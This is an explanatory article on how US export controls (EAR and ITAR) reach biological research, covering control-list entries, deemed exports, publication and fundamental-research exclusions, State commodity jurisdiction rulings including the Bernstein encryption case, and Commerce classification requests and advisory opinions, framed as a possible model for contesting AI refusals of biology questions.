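# Export-control classification requests and advisory opinions as rulings for researchers, and as a model for contesting AI refusals in biology

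## When export controls reach biological research

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical information to other countries and, in some cases, to foreign nationals at home. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from hostile states. In the United States they apply to some biological research because some of the organisms, instruments and know-how in laboratories could also help a weapons program. A biologist who wants to mail a bacterial strain to a colleague abroad, or to train a visiting student, may not know whether a rule covers her plan, and she wants an answer she can rely on before she acts. Export law lets her request a ruling, in which the body that applies the rule explains in writing how it applies to the facts she has described. A biologist usually gets no such ruling when an AI system declines to answer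 her question, so the export procedures may be worth studying as a model.

### Two sets of rules

Two federal departments administer most export controls. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the defense articles and services on the US Munitions List (USML) and related technical data and assistance. Columbia University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulation* describes the listed items as having inherent military properties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military or weapons uses.

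Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is subject to the EAR, unless another agency has exclusive control of it or one of several exclusions applies. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Commerce lists the items of most concern on the Commerce Control List (CCL), where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). All other items subject to the EAR are EAR99. According to the bureau's *Commodity Jurisdiction* guidance, most commercial products are EAR99 and can generally be exported without a license unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a restricted list or the intended use is prohibited.

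The first of an ECCN's five characters identifies one of ten broad categories, and the second identifies a product group: A for finished items and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. In 1C351, the entry for human and animal pathogens and toxins, the C stands for materials. Information about how to produce these pathogens and toxins has its own entry under E.

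The exporter normally works out the classification number herself, since Commerce does not routinely assign one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives her three ways to do it. She can ask the manufacturer, who may have exported the item before. She can classify it herself, which takes a technical understanding of the item and some familiarity with the list, because she has to compare the item's characteristics with the parameters in each plausible entry. Or she can ask BIS for an official classification. BIS staff will discuss a question by telephone but will not give a definitive classification over the phone. For a written answer, she can request a classification or an advisory opinion from BIS, or a commodity jurisdiction determination from State if she doubts which department's rules apply.

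Classification is only the first of four questions. The others are where the item is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. A listed pathogen can need a license for one country and none for another. In December 2023, for example, Commerce removed the license requirement on several pathogen, toxin and genetic-element entries for exports to members of the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their chemical and biological export controls. *Biological Controls*, slides by BIS division directors Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez, describes the change as a way to make exports to partners easier.

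### What the lists cover in biology

Curtin and colleagues note that biological controls have traditionally focused on agents that could serve as weapons, their genetic elements and the equipment for producing them. The main headings on Commerce's list follow that pattern and add software and technology.

| Kind of item | Entries on the Commerce Control List |
|---|---|
| Agents and toxins | 1C351 (human and animal pathogens, toxins); 1C354 (plant pathogens) |
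| Genetic material | 1C353 (genetic elements and genetically modified organisms) |
| Equipment | 2B352 (equipment for handling biological materials); 3A069 (certain laboratory instruments) |
| Software | 2D352 (certain software for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers) |
| Technology | 1E001 (development or production of listed materials); 3E069 (development or production of the instruments in 3A069) |

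The list keeps changing. A 2018 statute requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational" technologies that an interagency process identifies. Curtin and colleagues count 47 such controls, 31 of them targeting chemical and biological weapons. Commerce added the synthesizer software in October 2021, four marine toxins in January 2023 and some automated peptide synthesis equipment in December 2024. A laboratory's classifications from five years ago could therefore be wrong today, even if its holdings haven't changed.

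Commerce added the instruments in 3A069 to the list in January 2025 for a different reason. They are high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers for studying whole proteins. Commerce was concerned that these instruments, although they aren't equipment for producing pathogens, generate biological data good enough to help develop AI and biological design tools, and that some countries could use that combination for military advantage. So a proteomics group that has never handled a dangerous organism may now own a listed item.

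State's list has its own biological heading, Category XIV, for toxicological agents (chemical and biological) and associated equipment. The text of Category XIV in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes some agents that are otherwise on Commerce's list, once someone has altered them in specified ways. Certain antibodies and related materials are also defense articles if a Defense Department contract exclusively funded them to detect particular agents. Two laboratories that work on the same organism may therefore answer to different departments, and neither can tell which from the organism's name alone.

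Definitions complicate self-classification further. The EAR defines a toxin more narrowly than biologists do, as a deliberately isolated preparation or mixture, and excludes toxins present as contaminants of a clinical specimen or foodstuff. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes this definition in a separate part of the regulations, so a scientist who reads only the list heading would err, in this case on the side of caution, by treating such a contaminant as a controlled toxin.

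### How a conversation becomes an export

The EAR apply to "technology" as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines technology as information that someone needs in order to develop, produce, use, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including speech, drawings, formulae, models and whatever a visitor can learn by looking. Information outside this definition falls outside the EAR's licensing rules, even if it concerns a dangerous subject, so a scientist has to ask what the information would enable someone to do with a listed item.

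The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is known as a "deemed export". The Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as an oral or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals" such as refugees. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* page, the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

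Suppose an engineer at a US university is helping a manufacturer design a new flow cytometer of the listed kind, and has promised to keep the design secret. She explains the design to a postdoctoral researcher on a temporary visa. The design falls under 3E069 because it is information for the development of a listed instrument, and explaining it aloud counts as a release. The law treats the release as an export to the postdoc's home country, so she must check whether an export there needs a license. According to Curtin and colleagues, the national security control on these instruments requires a license for every destination outside one group of countries, subject to some license exceptions.

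The result changes if she only teaches him to load samples and run the machine. The 3E069 entry covers only development and production, and operating instructions are neither. The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* guidance makes the same distinction. Under the EAR, a foreign researcher in the United States may operate equipment without an export license, but passing on the technology behind it may require one. The distinction is workable in principle, but a long troubleshooting session could easily cross it.

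The ITAR have a parallel rule for technical data, but it treats nationality more strictly. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that State considers every country in which the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Commerce considers only the most recent. A researcher who was born in one country and later became a citizen of another can therefore raise a problem under the ITAR but not under Commerce's rules. The ITAR definition of technical data, which Berkeley Lab reproduces, excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

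### The exclusions for published information and fundamental research

If these rules applied to everything said in a laboratory, American universities could hardly function. Two exclusions free most of what academics do.

The first exclusion covers published information. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* places unclassified technology and software outside the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. They can be made available through a journal that anyone may subscribe to, an open library, a conference that the interested public can attend or a public website. The exclusion also lets an author send a manuscript or dataset before publication to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, or to researchers conducting fundamental research, as long as she intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it.

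The only published materials still subject to the EAR are some encryption software and files for making firearms, so published methods in pathogen research are not covered. A scientist may discuss such a method with a foreign colleague without an EAR license for the information, however alarming the subject. But Bureau of Industry and Security rules separately cover US persons' activities that relate to the proliferation of biological weapons, wherever those persons are and even if the underlying science is published.

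The second exclusion, for fundamental research, comes from a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD 189. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies that work together, quotes the directive's policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify federally funded university research where national security requires control. Section 734.8 now defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The EAR does not cover technology or software that arises from such research and that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that a large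 segment of academic research qualifies, whether or not a journal accepts the paper.

This exclusion has several edges, and a biologist can meet most of them in a single project:

- It frees what comes out of the research and leaves what goes into it under control. If a company lends a laboratory its confidential production process for a listed item, that process remains subject to the EAR while the laboratory works with it.
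- Restrictions on publication can end it. A sponsor may review a manuscript to protect a patent, if the delay is temporary, or to remove proprietary information that the sponsor itself supplied. A sponsor with a general right to veto publication is another matter, because the researchers are then no longer free to publish.
- Government funding does not end it unless specific national security controls come attached, such as a bar on foreign participants or an agency's right to withhold permission to publish. A general reminder in a grant agreement that export laws exist is not enough.
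- It covers information only. As East Tennessee State University's *Licenses and Exclusions* states, the exclusion does not extend to the transmission of material goods.

For biologists, the last of these matters most because their results often include a strain, a plasmid or a purified protein that other laboratories want, as well as data. A published paper about a listed organism can be sent anywhere, but exporting a vial of the organism still requires the usual analysis of classification, destination, recipient and use.

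The same results can also move in and out of export control. If a university decides to keep a finding proprietary, the technology in it becomes subject to the EAR; if the restriction later expires, the exclusion applies again. Control depends on what the researchers have agreed to and what they intend to publish, not on how dangerous the finding is. This makes the rule fairly predictable for someone who knows her contracts, and it explains why university export offices spend so much effort reading them.

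The ITAR version is narrower. According to *§ 120.34* (2022), CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulation, fundamental research belongs to the "public domain" only when it takes place at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. The EAR have no such limit, and the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* notes that fundamental research under them may occur at other facilities. Conferences must be in the United States to count under the ITAR. Public release in a form the definition does not otherwise list counts only after the responsible government agency approves it. Scientists at a private institute, or at a company that publishes openly, could therefore meet Commerce's requirements under the EAR and still have reason to ask State whether the ITAR restrict their work.

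### The cost of guessing wrong

A scientist who classifies her own work also bears the risk of misclassifying it. According to PolicyRisk, an online policy reference, a willful criminal violation carries a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach about $377,700 per violation. The civil figure is a rough guide, because PolicyRisk labels it as the cap under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whereas the EAR now rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Because criminal penalties require a willful violation, an honest mistake about an ECCN falls far short of the conduct that draws a prison term, but it can still bring a civil penalty.

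Export prosecutions of academics are rare, but a well-known one involved Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In 2002 he sent plague bacteria to Tanzania without the required Commerce Department license. A federal jury convicted him the following year on 47 counts, he received a two-year sentence, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005. Only three of the counts concerned the shipment. The rest concerned money from research contracts, so the case is poor evidence of the penalty for an export violation alone. It does show that prosecutors will treat an unlicensed shipment between researchers as a crime, and that a scientific purpose does not remove the need for a license.

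Universities have long complained that the boundaries are unclear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed export controls at universities in 2006 and called on Commerce and State to improve their guidance. In 2020, university officials told the office that the two departments' guidance did not adequately address issues more common at universities than in industry, such as fundamental research.

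## Commodity jurisdiction determinations by the State Department

A scientist can read both sets of regulations and still not know which department's rules apply to her work, for instance after her laboratory has altered a listed pathogen. The State Department resolves this with a commodity jurisdiction (CJ) determination, a written decision on whether an article or service is on the Munitions List.

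The procedure covers services, software and information as well as commodities. Under section 120.4 of the ITAR, people can use it when "doubt exists" about what the U.S. Munitions List covers. They can also use it to ask State to remove an item from the list, but State must notify Congress at least 30 days before doing so.

### Who may ask

Formally, anyone may file a request. US companies that make or export defense articles must register with DDTC, but the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* does not require a person who only wants a determination to register first. A university laboratory can therefore find out whether something it made is a defense article without first registering as a manufacturer.

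The manufacturer's consent is often the bigger hurdle. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076*, an exporter or representative who did not make the item must attach a letter in which the manufacturer authorizes the filing and agrees to the public release of basic facts about the product. Without the letter, State may return the request without action, which closes the case without a ruling. A biologist who engineered a strain herself should have little trouble, since she or her university is the maker, but she needs a company's cooperation to get a ruling on its instrument.

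This condition drew complaints in 2026, when State renewed the request form. Federal agencies must periodically justify the forms they ask the public to fill in, and State invited comments in January. Several commenters objected, in much the same terms, that members of the public could not submit a request without the manufacturer's permission and so could not use the form to alert DDTC to defense articles leaving the country without authorization. They wanted State to accept such submissions even if it returned them without action.

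The U.S. Department of State declined in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026), which appeared on 31 March. It replied that the CJ procedure is the wrong tool for reporting suspected violations and gave an email address and a telephone number for tips. State keeps tips confidential and will not discuss its response with the sender. It repeated that anyone may file a CJ request but acknowledged that it generally limits filings to the original manufacturer or its authorized representatives, because the manufacturer usually knows most about the item's development and past sales. If the manufacturer is unresponsive or unavailable, the filer can explain the lack of authorization in a letter, and State decides case by case whether to proceed. When State returns a request, more than one official reviews it to see whether specific changes by the filer would let it go forward.

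The reply is sensible for tips, since an outsider who reports someone else's shipment rarely has the design history that officials need for a ruling. But if a scientist uses another company's product and has her own reason to want a ruling, the reply leaves her dependent on an official's discretion whenever the company won't help.

### What the form demands

The filer normally submits Form DS-4076 electronically, with a cover letter summarizing the case. The instructions alone run to 16 pages. She has to describe what the item is, what it does, how it operates and what it works with. For software she adds the programming language, the operating system, the intended use and a top-level flowchart of the architecture. She must also tell State:

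- whether the developers knew that the item would go into a defense article, or into something outside the Munitions List;
- who paid for the work, with a copy of the contract or statement of work if the US government did;
- who has bought the item in the past five years, with military and civilian sales listed separately;
- whether identical or comparable items are available, including from foreign sources;
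- whether anyone has exported the item before or requested a Commerce classification for it.

The filer can also propose the Munitions List category and the ECCN that seem to fit best, and explain why. At the end she certifies that the information is accurate and complete.

Much of this suits a company with a product, a sales ledger and a compliance officer. A laboratory with a new genetic construct has no sales to report and probably no model number, so it enters "N/A" in those fields. The funding questions matter more to biologists because of the Munitions List's rule on antibodies, and a scientist may need her grants office to find the contract before she can answer them. State may return an incomplete request, and it may reject one in which the filer has written "see attached" where a description belongs.

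### How State decides

DDTC notifies Defense and Commerce when a case opens and closes. It consults both departments, other agencies and, in appropriate cases, industry. If State, Defense and Commerce disagree, they resolve the dispute under established procedures. State has final authority, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

Officials decide case by case whether the item meets the criteria of a defense article, or provides performance capabilities equivalent to those of an article on the list. The regulation directs them to consider the item's form and fit, its function and performance capability, and other information from the applicant, including the history of the item's design, development and use. "Form" is roughly the item's configuration and materials, and "fit" is its ability to connect with or become part of something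 else. For example, two valves may do the same job, but one may fit only a missile while the other fits any laboratory pump, and their design histories will probably differ too.

These criteria come from hardware, and some apply poorly to organisms. A bacterial strain, for example, has no obvious "fit". The decision presumably has to rest on function, performance and history, along with the specific alterations that the Munitions List describes for biological agents.

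State applies a different test to an item that no ordinary entry describes but that may give a critical military or intelligence advantage. Officials consider the item's function, its performance capability, and the controls other countries impose on similar items, and can then place it in Category XXI, the list's residual heading. An applicant who asks about an unusual technology therefore risks having State control something the list had not previously described, although exporting it without asking is also risky.

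### Deadlines and the wait

DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. The regulation does not define what that response must contain, and it sets no binding deadline for the final determination. If DDTC has not made a final determination after 45 days, the applicant may write to the director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy to ask for expedited processing, but the eCFR text sets no deadline for State to answer.

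Applicants do not gain permission to export on day 45 either. The procedure has no default rule, meaning a rule for what applicants may do if no answer arrives by the deadline, so their legal position stays the same as on the day they filed, however long they wait.

The U.S. Department of State tells filers that they may export an item while its review is pending, but it "strongly encourage[s]" them to treat the item as subject to the ITAR and to obtain any required license first. This is advice, so exporting the item during the review does not in itself break the law, but the filer bears the risk. If State later rules that the item is on the Munitions List, the filer has exported a defense article, and doing so without a license or exemption violates the ITAR. A cautious university will usually hold the shipment until State rules, so a slow answer affects it much as a refusal would.

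### How many people use it

The commodity jurisdiction (CJ) procedure handles few requests. In its 2026 renewal, State expected about 300 a year, each taking the filer an average of four hours, or 1,200 hours in all. The U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* explains that officials lowered the estimate to reflect the number of requests they receive. BIS, which is part of Commerce, gave State recommendations on 191 CJ requests in fiscal 2023. That figure is of the same order, but it counts Commerce's advice in an earlier year, so it does not measure State's intake.

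Three DDTC staff members process the requests, about 100 each per year. State estimates the annual cost to the government at $422,031, or roughly $1,400 per request. It charges filers no fee and values their time at about $98,000 a year in total.

The four-hour figure is probably too low for a scientist filing her first request. State assumes that US industry already holds most of the information for other purposes, such as business transactions, tax records and quality assurance, and it prices the time at a compliance officer's wage. A company filing its tenth request might well manage in four hours, but a scientist new to the process would have to learn the categories, trace the funding and write the technical description.

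### Biological items

Biological items can come before State under this procedure. Commerce's pathogen entry, which Florida International University reproduces in *ECCN 1C351*, refers readers to the Munitions List for modified agents. Form DS-4076 has a box for chemical or biological weapon characteristics, next to boxes for civil and military applications, and a filer who ticks it must add a detailed description.

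It is harder to establish how often biologists use the procedure. State generally publishes each item's name, description and determination, but its 2026 filings give only the total number of requests, not a breakdown by field. The filings contain no confirmed example of a ruling on an organism, a toxin or an antibody. A full record of what happens when researchers ask State about their own research is available only in cryptography.

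### Daniel Bernstein's encryption paper

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1990s. He worked on encryption, which makes a message unreadable to anyone without the right key. The Munitions List then covered much encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which convert an input into a fixed-size output from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, as the appeals judge Fletcher (1999) later recounted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. He devised a system called Snuffle to show that one could build encryption around a hash function.

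On 30 June 1992 Bernstein asked State for a determination on three items: a paper titled "The Snuffle Encryption System" and two source-code files, snuffle.c for encryption and unsnuffle.c for decryption. In *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* (1992), he explained that he wanted to post them to an international online discussion group so that academics could discuss them. The encrypting and decrypting portions were 15 lines of code each. He argued that they contained no cryptographic technology of their own because a separate hash function did all the cryptographic work.

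State answered on 20 August, after 51 days. In *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination*, Robinson (1992), the director of State's defense trade office, ruled that "Snuffle 5.0 Software" was a defense article and that Bernstein needed a license to export it. His one-sentence explanation described the software as a stand-alone cryptographic algorithm that was not part of a finished product. He did not address the argument about the hash function or mention the paper.

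Bernstein now had a ruling but still did not know whether he could publish his article. In March and April 1993 he wrote to State about information he described only hypothetically. Bryant (1993), the head of State's compliance and enforcement branch, replied in May that the office could not advise on a hypothetical and that Bernstein should submit the material itself for a determination. That summer Robinson (1993) told him that creating Snuffle as a hobby did not exempt him from being a manufacturer of defense articles, and that he apparently ought to register as one. Registration would not give him the right to export, but State would not issue a license without it. A researcher can therefore request a determination without registering, but may have to register if the ruling goes against her.

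On 15 July 1993 Bernstein tried to remove the ambiguity by splitting the material into five requests. They covered the paper, the two source files and two sets of English instructions, one for encrypting an input and one for programming a computer to encrypt. Bernstein later published a key to the requests' code names in *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for DJBCJF-2* (Bernstein, 1993).

State merged the requests and, in a single letter on 5 October, ruled that all five items were defense articles because they contained cryptographic source code (Robinson, 1993, *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction*). That was a fair description of the source files, but the paper consisted of analysis and equations, and the instructions were in English.

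A few months later, State separated text from code in another case. In the U.S. Department of State's *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994), dated 2 March, officials ruled that Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* was in the public domain and outside State's licensing authority, but they expressly excluded the book's two source-code disks from the ruling. In a second letter, also titled *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994) and dated 11 May, they ruled that the source-code disk was a defense article. The comparison with Bernstein is imperfect because Schneier's book was already public and Bernstein's paper was not. Still, State could evidently give different answers for an explanation and a program when it considered them separately.

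### How State's position changed

Bernstein sued in 1995. On 29 June of that year, nearly three years after his first request, State wrote to him that its rulings had covered only the two source files. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 1996), a digital-rights group that supported his suit, described the letter as telling him that he could publish the paper. However, State identified the instructions as technical data, which the ITAR also restrict.

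| Item | August 1992 ruling | October 1993 ruling | State's position from June 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | Not mentioned | Defense article | Not restricted |
| The two source files | Defense article | Defense article | Defense article |
| The English instructions | Not yet submitted | Defense article | Technical data, still restricted |

Government lawyers argued that Bernstein was wrong to think the earlier rulings covered his paper. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, an opinion dated 15 April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had every reason to think so. She called it "disquieting" that State had apparently classified the paper as a defense article for nearly two years and had changed course only after he sued. Bernstein had also appealed the first ruling within State, in a letter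 of 22 September 1993 titled *Commodity Jurisdiction appeal for snuffle 5.0 software*. State had still not decided that appeal when Patel wrote her opinion more than two and a half years later.

### What the courts held

A statute bars courts from reviewing State's decision that an item belongs on the Munitions List, and Bernstein did not dispute this. He argued instead that the law and the regulations violated the Constitution, and in April 1996 Patel let that challenge proceed. The government argued that source code was conduct because its purpose was to make a computer do something. Patel held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, reasoning that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also functional but are still speech. She did not decide whether State had classified the code correctly.

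In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, decided in December 1996, Patel (1996) ruled for Bernstein on the main question. She held that the licensing requirement for speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, which is a government restriction on speech before publication.

At about the same time, President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports from State to Commerce, which adopted its own licensing rules, and Bernstein added Commerce to his suit. On 25 August 1997, Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too and barred the government from enforcing them against him or others who wanted to use or publish his program, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed.

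On 6 May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld her judgment by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Fletcher objected that officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, with no more specific standard to guide them. She also objected that Commerce had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, but no time limit applied after a referral, and an applicant who was refused a license could not go to court. The majority concluded that the rules let the government restrain speech indefinitely and had discouraged valuable scientific expression.

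Less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew that opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel, which a majority of the court's active judges had voted for (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Lawyers can still use the withdrawn opinion's reasoning, but it binds no court. It also concerned Commerce's licensing rules for encryption, so even before it was withdrawn, it had not settled whether State applied its CJ criteria correctly to Snuffle.

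## Classification requests and advisory opinions from the Commerce Department

A scientist can ask Commerce for two kinds of ruling. In a classification request, she asks BIS which entry on the Commerce Control List describes her item, if any does. In a request for an advisory opinion, she can ask how BIS interprets other parts of the EAR, or whether a particular shipment would need a license. The regulations set a deadline for answering both kinds of request, whereas State has a deadline only for its preliminary response to a commodity jurisdiction request.

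### What a classification request contains

The applicant normally files online through a BIS system called SNAP-R. A request may cover up to six items, and BIS can accept more if they are related and the applicant explains how. She attaches specifications, papers or other literature with enough technical detail for officials to classify each item.

Section 748.3 of the EAR also requires the applicant to recommend a classification and justify it from the technical parameters in the entry she has chosen. If she can't settle on one, she must explain which ambiguity or gap stopped her. The applicant has therefore usually classified the item herself before filing, and the official can check a reasoned proposal instead of starting from nothing. This takes a newcomer time, because she has to learn her way around the list, but it lets her argue for the reading she thinks is right. She can still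 file if she doesn't understand the list's wording.

Commerce does not require the manufacturer's consent under Section 748.3, whereas the State Department generally expects it. A scientist can therefore ask Commerce about an instrument her laboratory bought, though she may still need the manufacturer's help with unpublished specifications.

Many classification requests are faulty because they lack detail. In its guidelines on common faults, BIS advises applicants to describe an item using the same parameters as the control list, since officials have to compare the two. Brochures and catalogs are useful but often omit some of those parameters because companies write them for other purposes. A request about know-how must also describe the related equipment, since most controls on technology depend on what the technology produces. Under the guidelines, someone who intends to make technical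 data or software publicly available, as many researchers do, needs no classification unless it is encryption software.

### Possible answers and the 14-day deadline

BIS can respond by naming an ECCN, down to the paragraph or subparagraph where appropriate, by finding that the item is EAR99, or by returning the request without action, which leaves the applicant with no ruling. An older BIS guide, *How to Request an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN)*, explains that officials will call to ask for missing data and will return the request if the applicant doesn't supply it in good time.

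Each classification has a CCATS number, named after the Commodity Classification Automated Tracking System. Applicants can cite this number when they later ask about a related item, which speeds up the review.

Section 750.2 of the EAR (BIS, 1996) commits BIS to answering every properly submitted classification request within 14 calendar days of receipt. It sets no consequence or default outcome for a late answer, so a scientist who has heard nothing by day 15 has the same permission to export as before she filed. She can wait or rely on her own classification at her own risk.

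A classification also assumes that the item is subject to Commerce's rules, the EAR. Applicants should establish before filing that no other agency has exclusive control of the item, and BIS warns that nobody may cite its classification as evidence that the government has decided this point. Section 750.2 is in some tension with that warning, because under it, BIS's answer will tell the applicant, for example, whether the item is subject to the EAR. A biologist who has altered a listed pathogen is safer getting State's determination first, then going to Commerce if State finds that the item is outside its jurisdiction.

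### A flow cytometer near the threshold

Suppose a university laboratory wants to lend a flow cytometer to a collaborator abroad. The instrument passes cells one at a time through laser light and records the light each cell scatters and the fluorescence of the dyes attached to it. This one has 24 detectors for fluorescence and two for scattered light. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so the laboratory can't ask how the company classified the model.

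The likely entry is 3A069. In the Federal Register's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), paragraph 3A069.a covers flow cytometers and cell sorters with 26 or more detectors or channels, and also those "specially designed" for spectral analysis. Spectral analysis uses many detectors together to record the full spectrum of each dye, instead of measuring each dye with its own detector.

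The laboratory's instrument has 24 detectors if only those for fluorescence count, and 26 if those for scattered light count too. The entry defines neither "detectors" nor "channels", so the laboratory can't settle the count by reading it more closely and has good reason to ask the Commerce Department.

The entry also excludes medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized for marketing, or that are exempt from premarket notification, if they are on a list required by the drug and device law. A hospital instrument can thus fall outside the entry even if it has more than 26 detectors. The exclusion does not apply to the laboratory's instrument, which it bought for research, because that model never had such an authorization or exemption.

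A good request would do the following:

- identify the instrument by make and model number;
- give the number of detectors of each kind and the number of channels;
- explain how the instrument separates the dyes, with design documents to show that its maker did not develop it for spectral analysis;
- state that the medical device exclusion does not apply;
- recommend a classification, and point out that the answer depends on whether the scattered-light detectors count.

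The laboratory might recommend 3A999, an entry for less closely controlled equipment. Commerce moved high-parameter cytometers out of 3A999 when it created 3A069, so an instrument below the 3A069 threshold plausibly remains in 3A999. BIS could also decide that no entry fits. The three possible classifications have quite different consequences.

| BIS's answer | Consequence for a loan abroad |
|---|---|
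| 3A069.a | The laboratory needs a license for every destination outside Country Group A:1, unless a license exception applies. For China, Macau and some other destinations, officials start from a presumption of denial. |
| 3A999 | The entry itself requires a license only for Iraq, Pakistan and North Korea. |
| EAR99 | The laboratory generally needs no license, unless the destination, the recipient or the use is restricted. |

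The answer would settle which row applies to this instrument. It would not approve the loan, because BIS would not yet have considered who the collaborator is or what he plans to do with the machine. The laboratory could also no longer rely on a ruling that had placed the instrument below the threshold if an engineer later added two fluorescence detectors, because the instrument would then have at least 26 detectors by either way of counting.

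Sometimes the laboratory can skip the request. Neither 3A069 nor 3A999 requires a license for countries in Country Group A:1, which are mostly US allies. If the collaborator works in one of them, the laboratory can check the recipient and the use without first resolving how to count detectors.

BIS expected the new controls to add about 1,170 licenses a year. It estimates that a submission takes 29.7 minutes on average, counting both license applications and classification requests. That estimate is surely too low for a laboratory that has to track down a defunct manufacturer's design documents.

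### Advisory opinions

Once the laboratory has its classification, it can request an advisory opinion on whether BIS would allow the loan. If the laboratory describes the destination, the recipient and the intended use, BIS will advise whether the loan needs a license and whether BIS is likely to grant one. A favorable opinion does not commit BIS to issue the license.

A person can also ask BIS to interpret the regulations without proposing a transaction. BIS limits classifications to the Commerce Control List, but it can interpret any provision of the EAR in an advisory opinion, including the definitions and exclusions that are important to universities.

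| | Classification request | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which entry, if any, describes this item? | What does this provision mean? Does this transaction need a license, and is BIS likely to grant one? |
| What the asker supplies | Technical specifications, a recommended classification and the reasons for it | For an interpretation, the question and contact details. For a transaction, all available information on the parties and the use, with model numbers, technical literature and the ECCN if she knows it |
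| How she files | Normally through SNAP-R | By mail, by email or through the BIS website |
| Deadline for an answer | 14 calendar days | 30 calendar days |

The formal requirements for an interpretation are light, but BIS often can't answer a question about research without detailed facts. *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) describes a question about whether a control on making advanced chips applied to a research facility that built only prototypes, had no capacity for serial production and sold nothing. BIS declined to answer in its public FAQs without more information, and suggested an advisory opinion request so that it could assess whether that facility's work was "development" or "production".

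### Published opinions that bear on research

BIS publishes opinions that it thinks may interest the public, removing identifying details from some. Its *Advisory Opinions* page lists about 40, dated 2003 to 2023. Several concern sharing technology with foreign nationals. Two from 2013 deal with deemed reexports, in which someone in one foreign country releases controlled technology to a national of another. The title of a June 2023 opinion states that no additional deemed export authorization is necessary to release licensed technology and software to "permanent and regular employees" in the United States. That could help an institution that already holds a license, although a visiting student may not count as such an employee.

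One opinion from 2023 is about an organization, whose name BIS removed, that was helping to develop aircraft standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The organization exchanged anonymized data on noise and carbon dioxide emissions with other participants, including its competitors. It argued that the data were "non-proprietary system descriptions", which the EAR exclude.

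BIS (2023) gave two reasons why such data could be outside the EAR. The first was that the data might not be "technology" as the EAR define it, and BIS found that the sample attached to the letter was not. The second was that the data might qualify for the exclusion the organization had asked about, which covers non-proprietary system descriptions. BIS had never defined that term, so it used a test from the explanation of a 2016 rule, which asks whether the holder would readily share the information with competitors. A biologist in an industry consortium could apply the same test to performance data from several companies' instruments, for example.

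BIS gave a firm answer about the sample, but said the other data were outside the EAR provided that they fitted the description in the letter. It warned that any change in the facts might change the obligations. The letter also shows how much an asker can shape an opinion, since the organization supplied the facts, a sample and the legal theory, and BIS worked through all of them.

#### The opinion on the word "gene"

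The newest opinion on the list, dated 25 September 2023, is the only one whose title clearly concerns biology. The requester, whose name BIS also removed, asked what "gene" means in 1C353, the entry for genetic elements and genetically modified organisms. Neither the entry nor the definitions in the EAR explain the word. The requester also asked for a minimum length for a sequence to count as a gene, noting that federal guidance for DNA suppliers used a fixed length for screening orders.

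BIS (2023) provided neither. It replied that the definition of "gene" depends on the context, and that it was still considering whether and how to issue public guidance. It rejected a length threshold because genes vary widely in length, and because some still work after losing much of their sequence while others stop working after a very small change.

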